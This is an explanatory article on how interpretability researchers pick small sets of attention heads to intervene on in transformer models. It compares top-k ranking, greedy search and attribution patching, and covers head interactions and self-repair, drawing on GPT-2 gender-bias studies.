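# Choosing a sparse set of attention heads to intervene on: top-k ranking, greedy search, random sampling and gradient methods compared

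## What is being chosen when heads are selected for intervention?

Head selection is a search problem in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. A transformer language model contains hundreds or thousands of small units called attention heads. To find out which heads produce some behaviour, such as a gender stereotype, a researcher alters a few of them while the model runs and measures how much the output changes. The problem is to find the small set of heads, within a fixed size limit, that changes the output most when altered together. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, chose such sets by ranking single heads and by greedy search. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, compared both methods with random sampling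 and with their own method, which learns the selection by gradient descent.

People want a small set of heads partly because an explanation that names every head in the model, though true, is useless. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) hold that a good causal explanation accounts for the most general effects with the fewest non-trivial causes. A small set also helps people who edit a model (change its weights in chosen places) or steer it (alter its activations as it runs), since every extra part they touch may disturb behaviour they wanted to keep. However, Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which the places that causal tests identified were not always the best places to edit.

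### Attention heads

A transformer processes text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers for each token position. Each layer updates these vectors in two ways. A multi-layer perceptron works on every position separately, while the attention heads move information between positions. For position i, a head computes attention weights α(i,j), one for each position j that it can draw on. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1. The head then takes a vector v(j) derived from each of those positions and forms the weighted sum:

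output(i) = Σⱼ α(i,j) · v(j)

The weights determine which positions the head takes information from, and the vectors v(j) contain that information. The layer concatenates the outputs of all its heads, applies a linear projection, and adds the result to the vector at position i, which later layers then use.

Some heads have a role that a person can recognise. In GPT2-small, the smallest standard version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, Vig and colleagues show a head in layer 5 that attends from a pronoun back to the occupation stereotypically associated with it. Such cases can mislead, because a single head nearly always has several functions.

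A model's total number of heads, N, is its number of layers times the number of heads per layer. The table gives N for four models that Yan and colleagues tested, along with the number of different sets of heads that could be chosen in each.

| Model | Layers × heads per layer | Heads (N) | Sets of exactly 10 heads | Sets of 20% of the heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 × 12 | 144 | 7.7 × 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10³⁰ |
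| GPT2-medium | 24 × 16 | 384 | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | about 2 × 10⁸² |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 × 32 | 512 | 3.1 × 10²⁰ | about 5 × 10¹⁰⁹ |
| GPT2-xl | 48 × 25 | 1,200 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | about 2 × 10²⁵⁹ |

### One intervention, step by step

An intervention replaces, zeroes or rescales something inside a head during a forward pass, the model's computation from input to output. Yan and colleagues illustrate replacement with the prompt "The technician told the customer that she". They score two continuations. In "could pay with cash", "she" is the customer, which fits the stereotype that technicians are men. In "had completed the repair", "she" is the technician, which goes against it.

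1. **Clean run.** The experimenter feeds in the prompt and records the probability of each continuation.
2. **Counterfactual run.** The experimenter changes "she" to "he", feeds in this counterfactual prompt, and stores the attention weights of every head.
3. **Run with copied values.** The experimenter feeds in the original prompt again, with "she". In the chosen heads the stored weights overwrite the current ones. All other heads compute as usual. The experimenter records the two probabilities once more.

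Any difference between steps 1 and 3 is due to the chosen heads, since the input text is the same in both. The two prompts differ only in their last word, and attention in GPT-2 runs only backwards, so the weights at all earlier positions are identical in the two runs. The copy therefore changes only how attention is distributed from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence.

A mask m records the choice: mᵢ is 1 if the experimenter intervenes on head i and 0 if not. With it, Yan and colleagues write step 3 in one line:

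h̄ᵢ = (1 − mᵢ) · fᵢ(ḡᵢ) + mᵢ · h′ᵢ

Here h′ᵢ is the stored counterfactual value, fᵢ is the head's ordinary computation, and ḡᵢ is the input that reaches the head in the altered run. If the experimenter overwrites a head in layer 5, an untouched head in layer 8 receives a changed input, so its output shifts too, and the measured effect includes that shift. If the layer-8 head is also in the set, its attention weights stay at their stored values whatever happens in layer 5. A head's contribution can therefore depend on which others are in the set.

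### Copying, zeroing and rescaling

Another option besides copying attention weights is *copying head outputs*, which replaces the whole weighted sum. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) uses this method. It flips a condition, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, puts the head's activation from the flipped sentence into the original run, and measures the change in the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

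Copying a head's attention weights can have a different effect from copying its output. For example, a head might always give nearly all its weight to the pronoun and pass on the pronoun's gender. Copying its weights between "she" and "he" prompts does nothing because they are the same in both, but copying its output may have a large effect because the output differs. A search that copies only weights will miss this head.

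*Zeroing* sets the head's output to zero and needs no counterfactual prompt. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. The drawback, according to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), is that zero has no special meaning for an activation. The paper considers the dataset average a slightly more principled replacement.

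Zeroing a head's output and replacing it with its average also test different things. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits the output into a fixed average and a part that varies with the input. Zeroing removes both, while replacement by the average removes only the varying part. A head with a nearly constant output can therefore look important when it is zeroed but unimportant when it is replaced by its average. In that paper's preliminary experiments, replacement by the average often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

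*Rescaling* multiplies the head's output by a factor. A factor of 0 is the same as zeroing, 1 leaves the head unchanged, and other values weaken or strengthen it, so rescaling is well suited to steering.

Mueller and colleagues describe the choice of replacement value as a trade-off between precision and coverage. Using values from a counterfactual prompt identifies components that respond to one contrast, such as "she" versus "he", but misses others that matter to the task. Using zeros or averages identifies any component with an influence, including those irrelevant to the task. In their example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" may make the verb "is" less likely after "dog", even though the neuron has no general role in grammatical agreement.

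A set of heads chosen under one operation may not suit another, so someone who selects heads by patching (copying activations between runs) but plans to edit by zeroing needs to retest the set. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) includes such a test. For each question, its procedure zeroes the heads selected by patching and, as a control, separately zeroes an equal number of random heads.

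### The metric

Vig and colleagues measure gender bias by a ratio, y: the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. Below 1 the model leans towards the stereotype, and at 1 it leans neither way. The *total effect* of changing a prompt is the proportional change in that ratio:

total effect = y(changed prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1

In the worked example, the model gives "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the figures are 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, which is about 92.6.

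The *indirect effect* uses the same formula but changes only the chosen internal parts, not the prompt, as in step 3 above. When those parts are a set of heads altered together, it is called the *set effect*, or the *single-head effect* if the set contains only one head.

The numbers in this example, which uses the technician sentence, are invented. Suppose "had completed the repair" has probability 0.020 in the clean run and "could pay with cash" has 0.050, so y is 0.40. With "he" in the prompt, both have probability 0.040, so y is 1.0 and the total effect is 1.0 / 0.40 − 1 = 1.5. With "she" in the prompt and ten heads overwritten, the probabilities are 0.024 and 0.048, so y is 0.50 and the set effect is 0.25, a sixth of the total effect.

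A high value means that the heads have a strong influence in one direction, not that intervening on them makes the model fair. A set that raised y from 0.40 to 3.0 would have an effect of 6.5, far more than a set that brought y to exactly 1.

Averaging over sentences also favors increases, because doubling the ratio counts as +1 and halving it as −0.5. A set of heads that doubles the ratio on half the sentences and halves it on the rest therefore scores +0.25.

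When a continuation has several tokens, Vig and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, while Yan and colleagues take the arithmetic mean. For two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.01, halving the smaller one lowers the geometric mean by 29% and the arithmetic mean by about half a percent. Effect sizes from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same sentences.

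Those sentences come from two collections that test whether gender stereotypes influence how a system resolves pronouns. WinoBias pairs two occupations with opposite gender stereotypes and supplies 160 usable examples from its development split. WinoGender pairs an occupation with another participant, such as a customer, and supplies 44.

The effects are much smaller than in the nurse example. For GPT2-small, Vig and colleagues report an average total effect of 0.115 on the 160 examples and 0.040 on the 44 examples. For GPT2-xl, the averages are 0.660 and 0.202. Swapping the pronoun therefore raises the ratio in GPT2-small by about 12% on average in the first collection and 4% in the second. With only 44 sentences, a few unusual ones can shift the average noticeably.

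### The problem and the size of the search

Write F(m) for the set effect of mask m, averaged over all examples in the dataset. Yan and colleagues state the task as

maximise F(m) over all m in {0,1}ᴺ, subject to m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N ≤ k

The number k (S in the paper) is the *budget*, the largest number of heads that the researcher will accept. Dividing it by N gives the *selected fraction*. The paper's term for this fraction is "sparsity level", which is easy to misread because a higher level means more heads. The constraint is "at most k" because the best set may contain fewer than k heads. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect when added to a set.

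The obvious method is to try every set. GPT2-small has about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ sets of exactly ten heads, and allowing smaller sets adds about 8%. The first theorem in Yan and colleagues describes how this count grows with the number of heads, N. If the maximum set size k is fixed, the count grows as Nᵏ, so for k = 10, doubling the number of heads multiplies the count by roughly a thousand. If k is a fixed fraction α of the heads, the count grows exponentially in N. For α below one half, it is of the order of 2^(N·H(α))/√N, where H(α) = −α log₂ α − (1 − α) log₂(1 − α) is the binary entropy. At α = 20%, the entropy is about 0.72, so each added head multiplies the count by about 1.65. For α of one half or more, the count is of the order of 2ᴺ, the number of all possible sets.

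Yan and colleagues compare search methods by counting *interventional runs*. Each run carries out step 3 for one set of heads on every example in the dataset and yields one value of F. The clean and counterfactual runs do not depend on the set of heads, so the experimenter can do them once and reuse the results.

The interventional run is a convenient unit, but the amount of computation it represents varies. A run takes longer on a bigger model, and it covers 160 prompts on WinoBias but 44 on WinoGender. The unit also fits poorly with gradient methods, which need backward passes and may use only part of the data at each step.

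Exhaustive search is impractical whichever unit is used. Yan and colleagues took half a minute on one GPU to test all 144 heads of GPT2-small individually on WinoGender. At that speed, testing every set of ten heads would take about five million years.

Finding the best set would be easy, despite the huge number of candidates, if a set's effect were the sum of its members' single-head effects. The researcher could sort the results of those 144 runs and keep the ten heads with the highest positive effects, without testing any combinations.

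## When do the effects of single heads add up?

Ranking finds the best set if effects are *additive*, that is, if they sum as just described. With aᵢ for the effect of head i alone, the proof takes two lines:

F(S) = Σ aᵢ over the heads i in S

F(S) ≤ the sum of the k largest positive aᵢ = F(top-ranked heads), for any S of at most k heads

The second line holds because no k numbers on a list can add up to more than the k largest, and negative numbers only lower the total.

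Ranking can also succeed when effects don't add up exactly. The bias metric is a proportional change in a ratio, so a head with an effect of 0.1 on some sentence multiplies the ratio by 1.1. If two such heads act independently, their joint effect is 1.1 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.21, slightly more than the sum of 0.20. In general, effects a and b combine to a + b + ab. On a single sentence, ranking still finds the set with the largest joint effect, because the heads with the largest factors give the largest product.

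When effects are averaged over sentences, the joint effect of two heads also depends on which sentences each head affects. Suppose two heads each double the ratio on half of the sentences, so that each has an average effect of 0.5. Their joint effect is 1.0 if they act on different halves, but 1.5 if they act on the same half, because the ratio quadruples there. The single-head effects are the same in both cases, so ranking heads by those effects cannot show which pair is better.

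### An example with five heads

In this invented example, heads A, B, C, D and E have single-head effects of 5, 4.5, 2, 0.5 and 0.5, and the budget is two heads.

| Pair | Sum of single-head effects | Joint effect | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9.5 | 5.5 | −4 |
| A and C | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| B and C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |
| D and E | 1 | 9 | +8 |
| The other six pairs | 2.5 to 5.5 | equal to the sum | 0 |

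Heads A and B are *redundant*. They do largely the same thing, so their joint effect is smaller than the sum of their individual effects. Heads D and E are *synergistic*, meaning their joint effect is larger than the sum.

Ranking selects A and B, for an effect of 5.5. A and D would do at least as well, although D has almost no effect alone. Greedy search, which adds one head at a time, starts with A, tries each remaining head with it, and keeps C, for an effect of 7. The best pair is D and E, with an effect of 9. Greedy search misses it because neither head looks worth adding until the other is in the set.

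### Measurements for and against additivity

Vig and colleagues tested five versions of GPT-2 on WinoBias. They overwrote each head's attention weights separately and added up the effects, then overwrote all heads at once. The two figures differed by 0.7% to 11.3%, depending on the model. They concluded that heads work mostly independently and capture different aspects of gender bias. The three strongest heads in GPT2-small fit this reading. The layer-5 head attends to the stereotypical occupation, another attends to the words after it, and the third attends to the anti-stereotypical occupation.

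Two features of the experiment make this result more likely. First, Vig and colleagues by default dropped sentences on which swapping the pronoun lowered the ratio, along with the quarter of the rest on which the swap had the weakest effect. This left 87 of the 160 examples for GPT2-small. Second, the intervention acts only at the pronoun, so the vectors that a head draws from earlier positions stay the same when other heads are overwritten. What an overwritten head adds at the pronoun therefore hardly depends on which other heads are overwritten.

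In the same paper, the effects of single neurons, the individual numbers in a model's internal vectors, don't come close to adding up. In GPT2-small, on simple sentences about professions, the single-neuron effects sum to 4.0, but replacing all neurons at once has an effect of 112.3. Part of the gap may arise because the effects multiply. For a single sentence, thousands of small independent effects that sum to 4.0 can compound to as much as e⁴ − 1, or about 54.

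Yan and colleagues tested attention heads in pairs. For heads i and j they computed

d(i,j) = F({i,j}) − F({i}) − F({j})

which is the deviation in the table above. They did this on WinoBias for the 36 heads in layers 6, 8 and 9 of GPT2-small, which form 630 pairs. Their heat map contains both positive and negative deviations, and they conclude that linear approximations do not hold in general. However, they give no average or maximum deviation in the text, so the finding establishes that interactions exist without saying how much they matter. The map also covers only 6% of the model's 10,296 pairs. It leaves out layers 4 and 5, which supplied the first six heads in Vig and colleagues' greedy search.

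Both results can be true. The effect of any set is the sum of its single-head effects, the deviations of all its pairs, and further terms for interactions among three or more heads. Across all 144 heads, thousands of positive and negative pair deviations can nearly cancel. Ten top-ranked heads form only 45 pairs, and these are not a random sample. Strong heads may be strong because they have the same function, in which case ranking selects redundant heads.

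If the joint effect of D and E in the invented example were 5 instead of 9, their deviation would be +4, which would cancel the −4 of A and B. With no interactions among larger groups of heads, all five heads together would then have an effect of 12.5, the sum of their single-head effects. Ranking would still select A and B, whose joint effect is 5.5, although A and C would give 7. So even if effects add up over the whole model, ranking may not choose a good small set.

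Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, tested how well the summed effects of single components predict the effect of zeroing sets of intermediate size. They worked with image classifiers, and their components were convolution filters or rows of weight matrices instead of attention heads. In a vision transformer with 82,944 components, they zeroed random sets and compared the true outputs with the predictions from the sums. The average correlation fell from 0.65 when they zeroed 5% of the components to 0.39 when they zeroed 10%.

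Shah and colleagues then kept the additive formula but fitted its scores by linear regression. They zeroed 200,000 random sets of components, recorded the outputs, and found the one score per component that best predicted them. The correlations rose to 0.76 and 0.58. A fitted score reflects a component's average contribution when other components are also zeroed, whereas a single-component effect measures its contribution when the rest of the model is intact. Yan and colleagues list this work among the findings that their pairwise deviations contradict. The conflict is weaker than that suggests, because Yan and colleagues test sums of single-head effects, while Shah and colleagues fitted their scores to the effects of zeroing whole sets.

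### Heads that work in a chain

Some interactions arise because a later head uses what an earlier head has written. Yan and colleagues cite induction heads, a mechanism that needs two heads in different layers to raise the probability of a token. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again. A head in an early layer adds to the position of "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came before it. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer uses this information to attend to that position and raises the probability of "Lovelace".

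The intervention determines whether such a pair appears redundant or synergistic. The table shows two idealised cases, where 1 is the full strength of the behaviour. In one column, the experimenter removes heads from a run in which both work, and in the other, copies working outputs into a run in which neither works.

| | Removing heads | Copying in working outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: the behaviour needs both heads | 1 for either head, 1 for both: redundant | 0 for either head, 1 for both: synergistic |
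| Backup: either head is enough | 0 for either head, 1 for both: synergistic | 1 for either head, 1 for both: redundant |

Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one misses heads that can replace each other, while ranking them by the effect of copying each one misses heads that only work together.

### Heads that compensate for a loss

The backup case occurs in real models, where researchers call it *self-repair*. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises its history, starting with a circuit that completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to". Name-mover heads copy the correct name, "Anna", to the output. When researchers ablate these heads (remove their contribution), backup heads engage, and other heads that normally suppress the correct name suppress it less.

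In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), one backup head in layer 10 of GPT2-small adds only 0.07 to the gap between the scores of the correct and the wrong name when the model is intact, but 0.21 after the main name movers are removed. A random comparison head stays near zero after the same removal. Ranking heads by direct contribution in the intact model would place this backup low, but its attention can identify it, because it already attends strongly to the correct name. Across 96 prompts, attention to that name separated known backup heads from control heads with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

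*The Hydra Effect* (2023) uses a toy model to separate self-repair from a different phenomenon with the same symptom. One component outputs x, which normally equals the input u. A second component responds with f, and the model's output is y = x + f. The experimenter sets x to 0 and sees no change in y. There are two simple explanations:

- **Erasure:** f = −x. The second component always cancels the first, so y is 0 before and after the intervention.
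- **Self-repair:** f = 0 while x equals u, and f = u otherwise. The second component replaces the first when it fails, so y is u before and after.

Zeroing both components distinguishes erasure from self-repair. Under erasure, y remains 0, whereas under self-repair it falls from u to 0, even though zeroing either component alone changes nothing. The self-repairing pair is an extreme version of D and E in the invented example, because each single effect is zero and the joint effect equals the whole output.

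An apparent backup may be a head that opposes the removed one. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this opposition is already present in the intact model. If one head raises the correct name's score and another lowers it in proportion, removing the first also weakens the second, so the net loss is smaller than expected. The paper also cites work by Rushing and Nanda that attributes part of self-repair to layer normalisation, which rescales a position's vector to a standard size. Removing one head's output can shrink the vector, and rescaling then makes the remaining contributions count for more.

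*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) tracked both kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, while removing ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) one at a time. The backup response grew with each removal. The heads that suppress copying weakened, and by the tenth removal they had almost no suppression left to release. Releasing suppression can therefore soften the loss of the first few heads but not of many more, so the effect of removing one head depends on how many others are already gone.

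These studies remove head outputs, whereas Vig et al. and Yan et al. copy attention weights from another valid prompt. A head with copied weights still produces an output, so it may not trigger backups in the same way. Self-repair is a good reason to distrust sums of ablation effects, but no one has shown that it causes the deviations on WinoBias.

### Heads that lower the effect

In GPT2-small, Vig and colleagues needed only ten heads to match the effect of all 144 on WinoBias. The other 134 add nothing on balance because many of them reduce the effect. Yan and colleagues found that about half of the heads or neurons in every model they evaluated collectively raised the metric and the other half lowered it, which they describe as a "half-half" rule.

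Negative effects are consistent with additivity; if effects added up, ranking would leave out the heads that have them. The half-half rule provides another test. If about half of the heads have positive effects on their own, the top 40% should all be such heads, and if effects added up, including more of them should never lower the total.

Yan and colleagues' results for Llama-3.2-1B fail this test. On WinoGender, the top-ranked 10% of heads have a joint effect of 0.450, but the top 40% have only 0.366. In GPT2-medium, on WinoBias, the best single head has an effect of 0.377, while the top 38 heads together have 0.374. The difference is tiny, but the other 37 heads should have increased the effect. The test assumes that the half-half rule describes single-head effects, which the paper's word "collectively" leaves open.

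A head that helps alone can also do harm in a set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) tested this in pools of eight heads from Pythia-410M. Adding a head to an existing set lowered the score in 17% to 31% of the measured cases, depending on the type of prompt. Some of these losses may come from the scoring rule, which penalises a set for changing the output too much as well as too little.

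### A bound on the gap

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the sum of single-head effects can be from the true effect of a set. Each of their prompts has 150 Bs and 50 Cs, or the reverse, followed by 50 As. The model then chooses between two answer words, neither of which is correct. The *count effect*, Δ, is the change in the gap between the two words' scores when the majority symbol changes from C to B.

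The sum in the theorem is not a sum of single-head effects. It uses each head's *attribution*, sᵢ, which is the part of the count effect that the head writes directly into the score gap at the last position of the prompt. Attribution leaves out everything that later layers do with the head's output. For a set of heads H, let A(H) be the sum of the attributions and N(H) the signed drop in the count effect when the experimenter zeroes all the heads in H together. The theorem, which the paper labels T1, states that

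|N(H) − A(H)| ≤ ε(H)

The proof defines r(H) as the error in the sum's prediction, so that N(H) = A(H) − r(H). The bound then follows from the assumption that |r(H)| ≤ ε(H). Li and colleagues prove the same bound for replacing the heads' outputs with averages from prompts with the opposite count, under a corresponding assumption.

Everything difficult is inside r(H): chains, backups, opposing heads and normalisation. The theorem does not show that this error is small, and Li and colleagues state plainly that its smallness is an additional assumption. What the theorem provides is a way to carry a known error through to other quantities. For instance, applying it to the whole set and to each head separately gives a bound on the failure of additivity itself:

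|N(H) − Σ N({i})| ≤ ε(H) + Σ ε({i})

For ten heads, the right-hand side contains eleven error terms, so even small errors for single heads can permit a large gap.

The error also matters more when the behaviour is weak. Li and colleagues score sets relative to Δ, so an error of ε becomes an error of ε/|Δ| in the score. An error of 0.1 could shift the score by 0.42 when all the Bs are placed first (Δ = 0.239), but by only 0.03 when the symbols are in random order (Δ ≈ 3.18).

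Li and colleagues sampled 500 sets of heads for each of four symbol orderings in Pythia-410M. The correlation between a set's summed attribution and its measured effect ranged from 0.84 to 0.92 when the heads were zeroed, and from 0.76 to 0.88 when they were replaced by averages. Sums are thus a useful guide to which sets have large effects, at least in this task. But a correlation does not bound the error for any particular set, and Li and colleagues caution that it does not guarantee a correct ranking either. A search needs the right order among the few best sets, and that order can be seriously wrong even when the correlation across 500 sampled sets is high.

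## How does top-k ranking choose heads, and how cheaply can the scores be had?

Top-k ranking scores every head on its own and selects the k heads with the highest scores. With the single-head effect as the score, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each head i, intervene on that head alone across the whole dataset and record F({i}).
2. Sort the heads from the highest effect to the lowest.
3. Keep the first k heads, leaving out any whose effect is zero or negative.

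Step 1 takes N interventional runs, or 144 for GPT2-small and 1,200 for GPT2-xl. Sorting takes almost no time. Only step 3 uses the budget, so one ranking works for every budget. For example, the five-head set is the first half of the ten-head set. Measuring the joint effect of a selected set takes one more run. The method's weakness is that single-head scores contain no information about how heads combine.

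Sorting by signed effect suits a researcher who wants to raise the metric. Sorting by absolute effect ranks heads that strongly lower the metric alongside heads that strongly raise it. This helps find every head with a role in a behaviour, but intervening on the whole set at once may change little because the effects can cancel. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate behaviours inside language models, grades these two aims separately. One grade rewards finding components that improve the model's performance on a task, and the other rewards finding components with any strong effect.

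### Causal and correlational scores

A score is causal if the researcher gets it by altering the head and measuring the model's output, and correlational if it only describes what the head's output contains.

Vig and colleagues rank heads by a causal score, the indirect effect. Researchers who study *function vectors*, compact representations of a task built from the outputs of a few heads, do the same. In the version that *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) describes, the researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, replaces one head's output with its average over clean prompts, and measures the change.

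*Probe accuracy* is a correlational measure. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label, such as whether a statement is true, from a head's output. Inference-time intervention, a 2023 method for steering models towards truthful answers, ranks heads by probe accuracy. Vig and colleagues object to probes in general because a component may contain information by coincidence, without the model using it, and because it is hard to separate what the probe has learned from what the model has learned.

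*Alignment with a concept* is correlational too. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) compute it from the model's unembedding matrix, which has one vector per vocabulary token and converts the model's final internal vector into next-token scores. For the concept "countries", they keep only the vectors of country names. They find the vector that best matches a head's outputs over many prompts and fit the outputs with it. They then repeatedly add the vector that best matches what remains, refitting with all the chosen vectors each time. After about 50 rounds, the head's score is the fraction of the variance in its outputs that the chosen vectors explain.

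They then tested the ranking by reversing the sign of the selected heads' outputs in the language model Mistral-7B. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, made the model noticeably worse on quiz questions whose answer is a country, while its performance on other questions declined more gradually. Reversing random heads from the same layers made no significant difference. Reversing 32 heads selected for toxic language reduced the number of toxic responses to 66% of the original on one collection of prompts and 49% on another, compared with 113% and 95% for random sets of 32 heads.

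A correlational score can therefore identify heads with a causal influence, but only the intervention provides evidence of that influence. The choice of score also matters. For comparison, Basile and colleagues ranked heads by the average score their outputs gave to country tokens. Reversing the heads chosen this way damaged answers about countries and all other answers equally.

Both correlational scores take little compute, since one forward pass per prompt records the outputs of all heads. However, concept alignment gives higher scores to heads that write the concept's own tokens. The early head of an induction pair, which only supplies information to a later head, could score low even if the behaviour depends on it.

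### How researchers set k

Researchers often try several values of k instead of deriving one. Basile and colleagues report results for 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 heads. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) takes k from earlier research where possible. For the task of completing a sentence with the right name, it cuts the GPT-2 ranking at 20 heads because the known circuit has that many. The MIB benchmark scores a method on its results across ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them.

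Ranking produces nested sets of heads, so plotting results against k takes only one extra run for each set size. A researcher can then pick the k at which the curve levels off. The curve can also fall, as the Llama-3.2-1B results on WinoGender did between 10% and 40% of the heads, so a researcher who tests only the largest practical set may miss a smaller one that works better.

### Attribution patching

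N runs are practical for GPT2-small, but compute becomes a problem with larger models, long datasets, or parts smaller than heads. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations when a 70-billion-parameter model processes a 1,024-token prompt, and scoring each activation would take its own forward pass.

*Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced it as a linear approximation to activation patching:

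estimateᵢ = (a′ᵢ − aᵢ) · ∂M/∂aᵢ

Here aᵢ is the activation of head i on the original prompt, a′ᵢ is its activation on the counterfactual prompt, and M is the metric. The gradient ∂M/∂aᵢ gives the rate at which M changes when each number in aᵢ changes slightly. Multiplying it by the actual change gives the effect that patching would have if M changed at that rate all the way. The procedure for one pair of prompts is:

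1. Run the model on the original prompt and store the activations of every head.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and store those activations as well.
3. Run a backward pass from M through the original run. Backpropagation works from the output towards the input and produces the gradient for every activation on the way.
4. For each head, multiply the difference between the two activations by the gradient, number by number, and add up the products.

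As an invented example, suppose a head's output has only two numbers. They are (1.0, 0.5) on the original prompt and (0.6, 1.5) on the counterfactual prompt, and the gradient is (0.2, 0.3). The estimated effect is

(0.6 − 1.0) × 0.2 + (1.5 − 0.5) × 0.3 = −0.08 + 0.30 = 0.22

Only step 4 depends on the number of heads, and it takes negligible compute compared with a pass through the model. If a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, a common rule of thumb, the whole procedure takes the equivalent of about four forward passes per prompt pair. Real patching of every head in GPT2-xl takes 1,202 forward passes, about 300 times as many.

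The formula works equally well for the intervention that Vig et al. and Yan et al. use, where the activations are the head's attention weights instead of its output.

Their metric suits attribution patching less well, however, because a ratio of probabilities is strongly nonlinear. Suppose patching a head raises the logarithm of the ratio by 1, at a constant rate. The ratio grows by a factor of e, so the true effect is 1.72, but the gradient at the starting point predicts 1. Estimating the change in the logarithm removes this error. When both continuations are single tokens, that logarithm equals the *logit difference*, the gap between the model's raw scores for the two tokens. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference may favour attribution patching because it is linear in these raw scores.

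### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identify two situations in which the estimate is far too small, so that an important component drops down the ranking.

*Saturation* arises in the softmax, the function that turns a head's raw scores for each position into attention weights. The head computes these scores by matching a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each position it can attend to. When one position already has nearly all the weight, a small change in the scores barely changes the weights, so the gradient is close to zero. A large change can still shift weight to other positions.

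Suppose a head attends to two positions and the first scores 6 points higher, so its attention weight is 0.9975. If patching the query makes the scores equal, the weight drops to 0.5, a change of −0.4975. The gradient at the starting point is about 0.0025 per point, so the linear estimate of the change is −0.015, about 34 times too small.

The *QK fix* addresses this problem by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched query or key, and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. Patching attention weights or head outputs directly avoids the problem in the patched head, because the intervention comes after that head's softmax. The problem can still occur in later heads, whose queries and keys depend on the patched head's output.

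*Cancellation* occurs when a head affects the output in opposite directions along two routes. Suppose its direct effect is +1.00 and its effect through later layers is −0.95, for a total of +0.05. If the gradient overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.9975 = 0.0025, one twentieth of the true total.

To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues run one extra backward pass per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the opposing effect exposes the head's direct effect. They call this step GradDrop and combine it with the QK fix in their improved method, AtP*. GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt. In that case, they recommend the QK fix alone for attention components.

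### Checking the leading candidates

Neither fix makes the estimates exact, so Kramár and colleagues use them as a first filter, then measure each component by real patching, starting with the largest absolute estimate. This moves heads that attribution patching overrated down the ranking, but an underrated head moves up only if they go far enough down the list to measure it.

In Zhang and Wang's example from GPT-2 on the name-completion task, head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. A researcher who took the top 20 estimates would miss this head. Patching the top 30 would find it and rank it correctly among them, with 30 interventional runs instead of 144.

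It is harder to decide how far down the list to check when the true ranking is unknown. Kramár and colleagues propose a test for the components below the cut. They patch random subsets of these components and compare the average effect of subsets that include a given component with that of subsets without it. From these differences they calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component the filter missed. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, so it is least reliable where heads interact strongly.

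In their experiments on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the components with the largest effects using less computation than any alternative. However, they scored each head's query, key, value and output separately at each token position, and they assessed the order of the estimates, not their size.

### How accurate are the estimates for heads?

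Zhang and Wang measured the errors on 14 combinations of model and task. They averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, then divided by the range of the true effects.

| Task | Combinations | Smallest error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5 | 14.8% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 22.3% (Pythia-410M) |
| Completing a date range with a later year | 4 | 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B) | 44.1% (GPT-2) |
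| Recalling a fact | 5 | 41.6% (Qwen2.5-1.5B) | 68.7% (Pythia-410M) |

The error depends at least as much on the task as on the model, and the prompts may explain part of the difference between tasks. Zhang and Wang swapped one name for another in the names task, but in the other two tasks they replaced a token with a random one, which can move activations far in directions that ordinary text would not.

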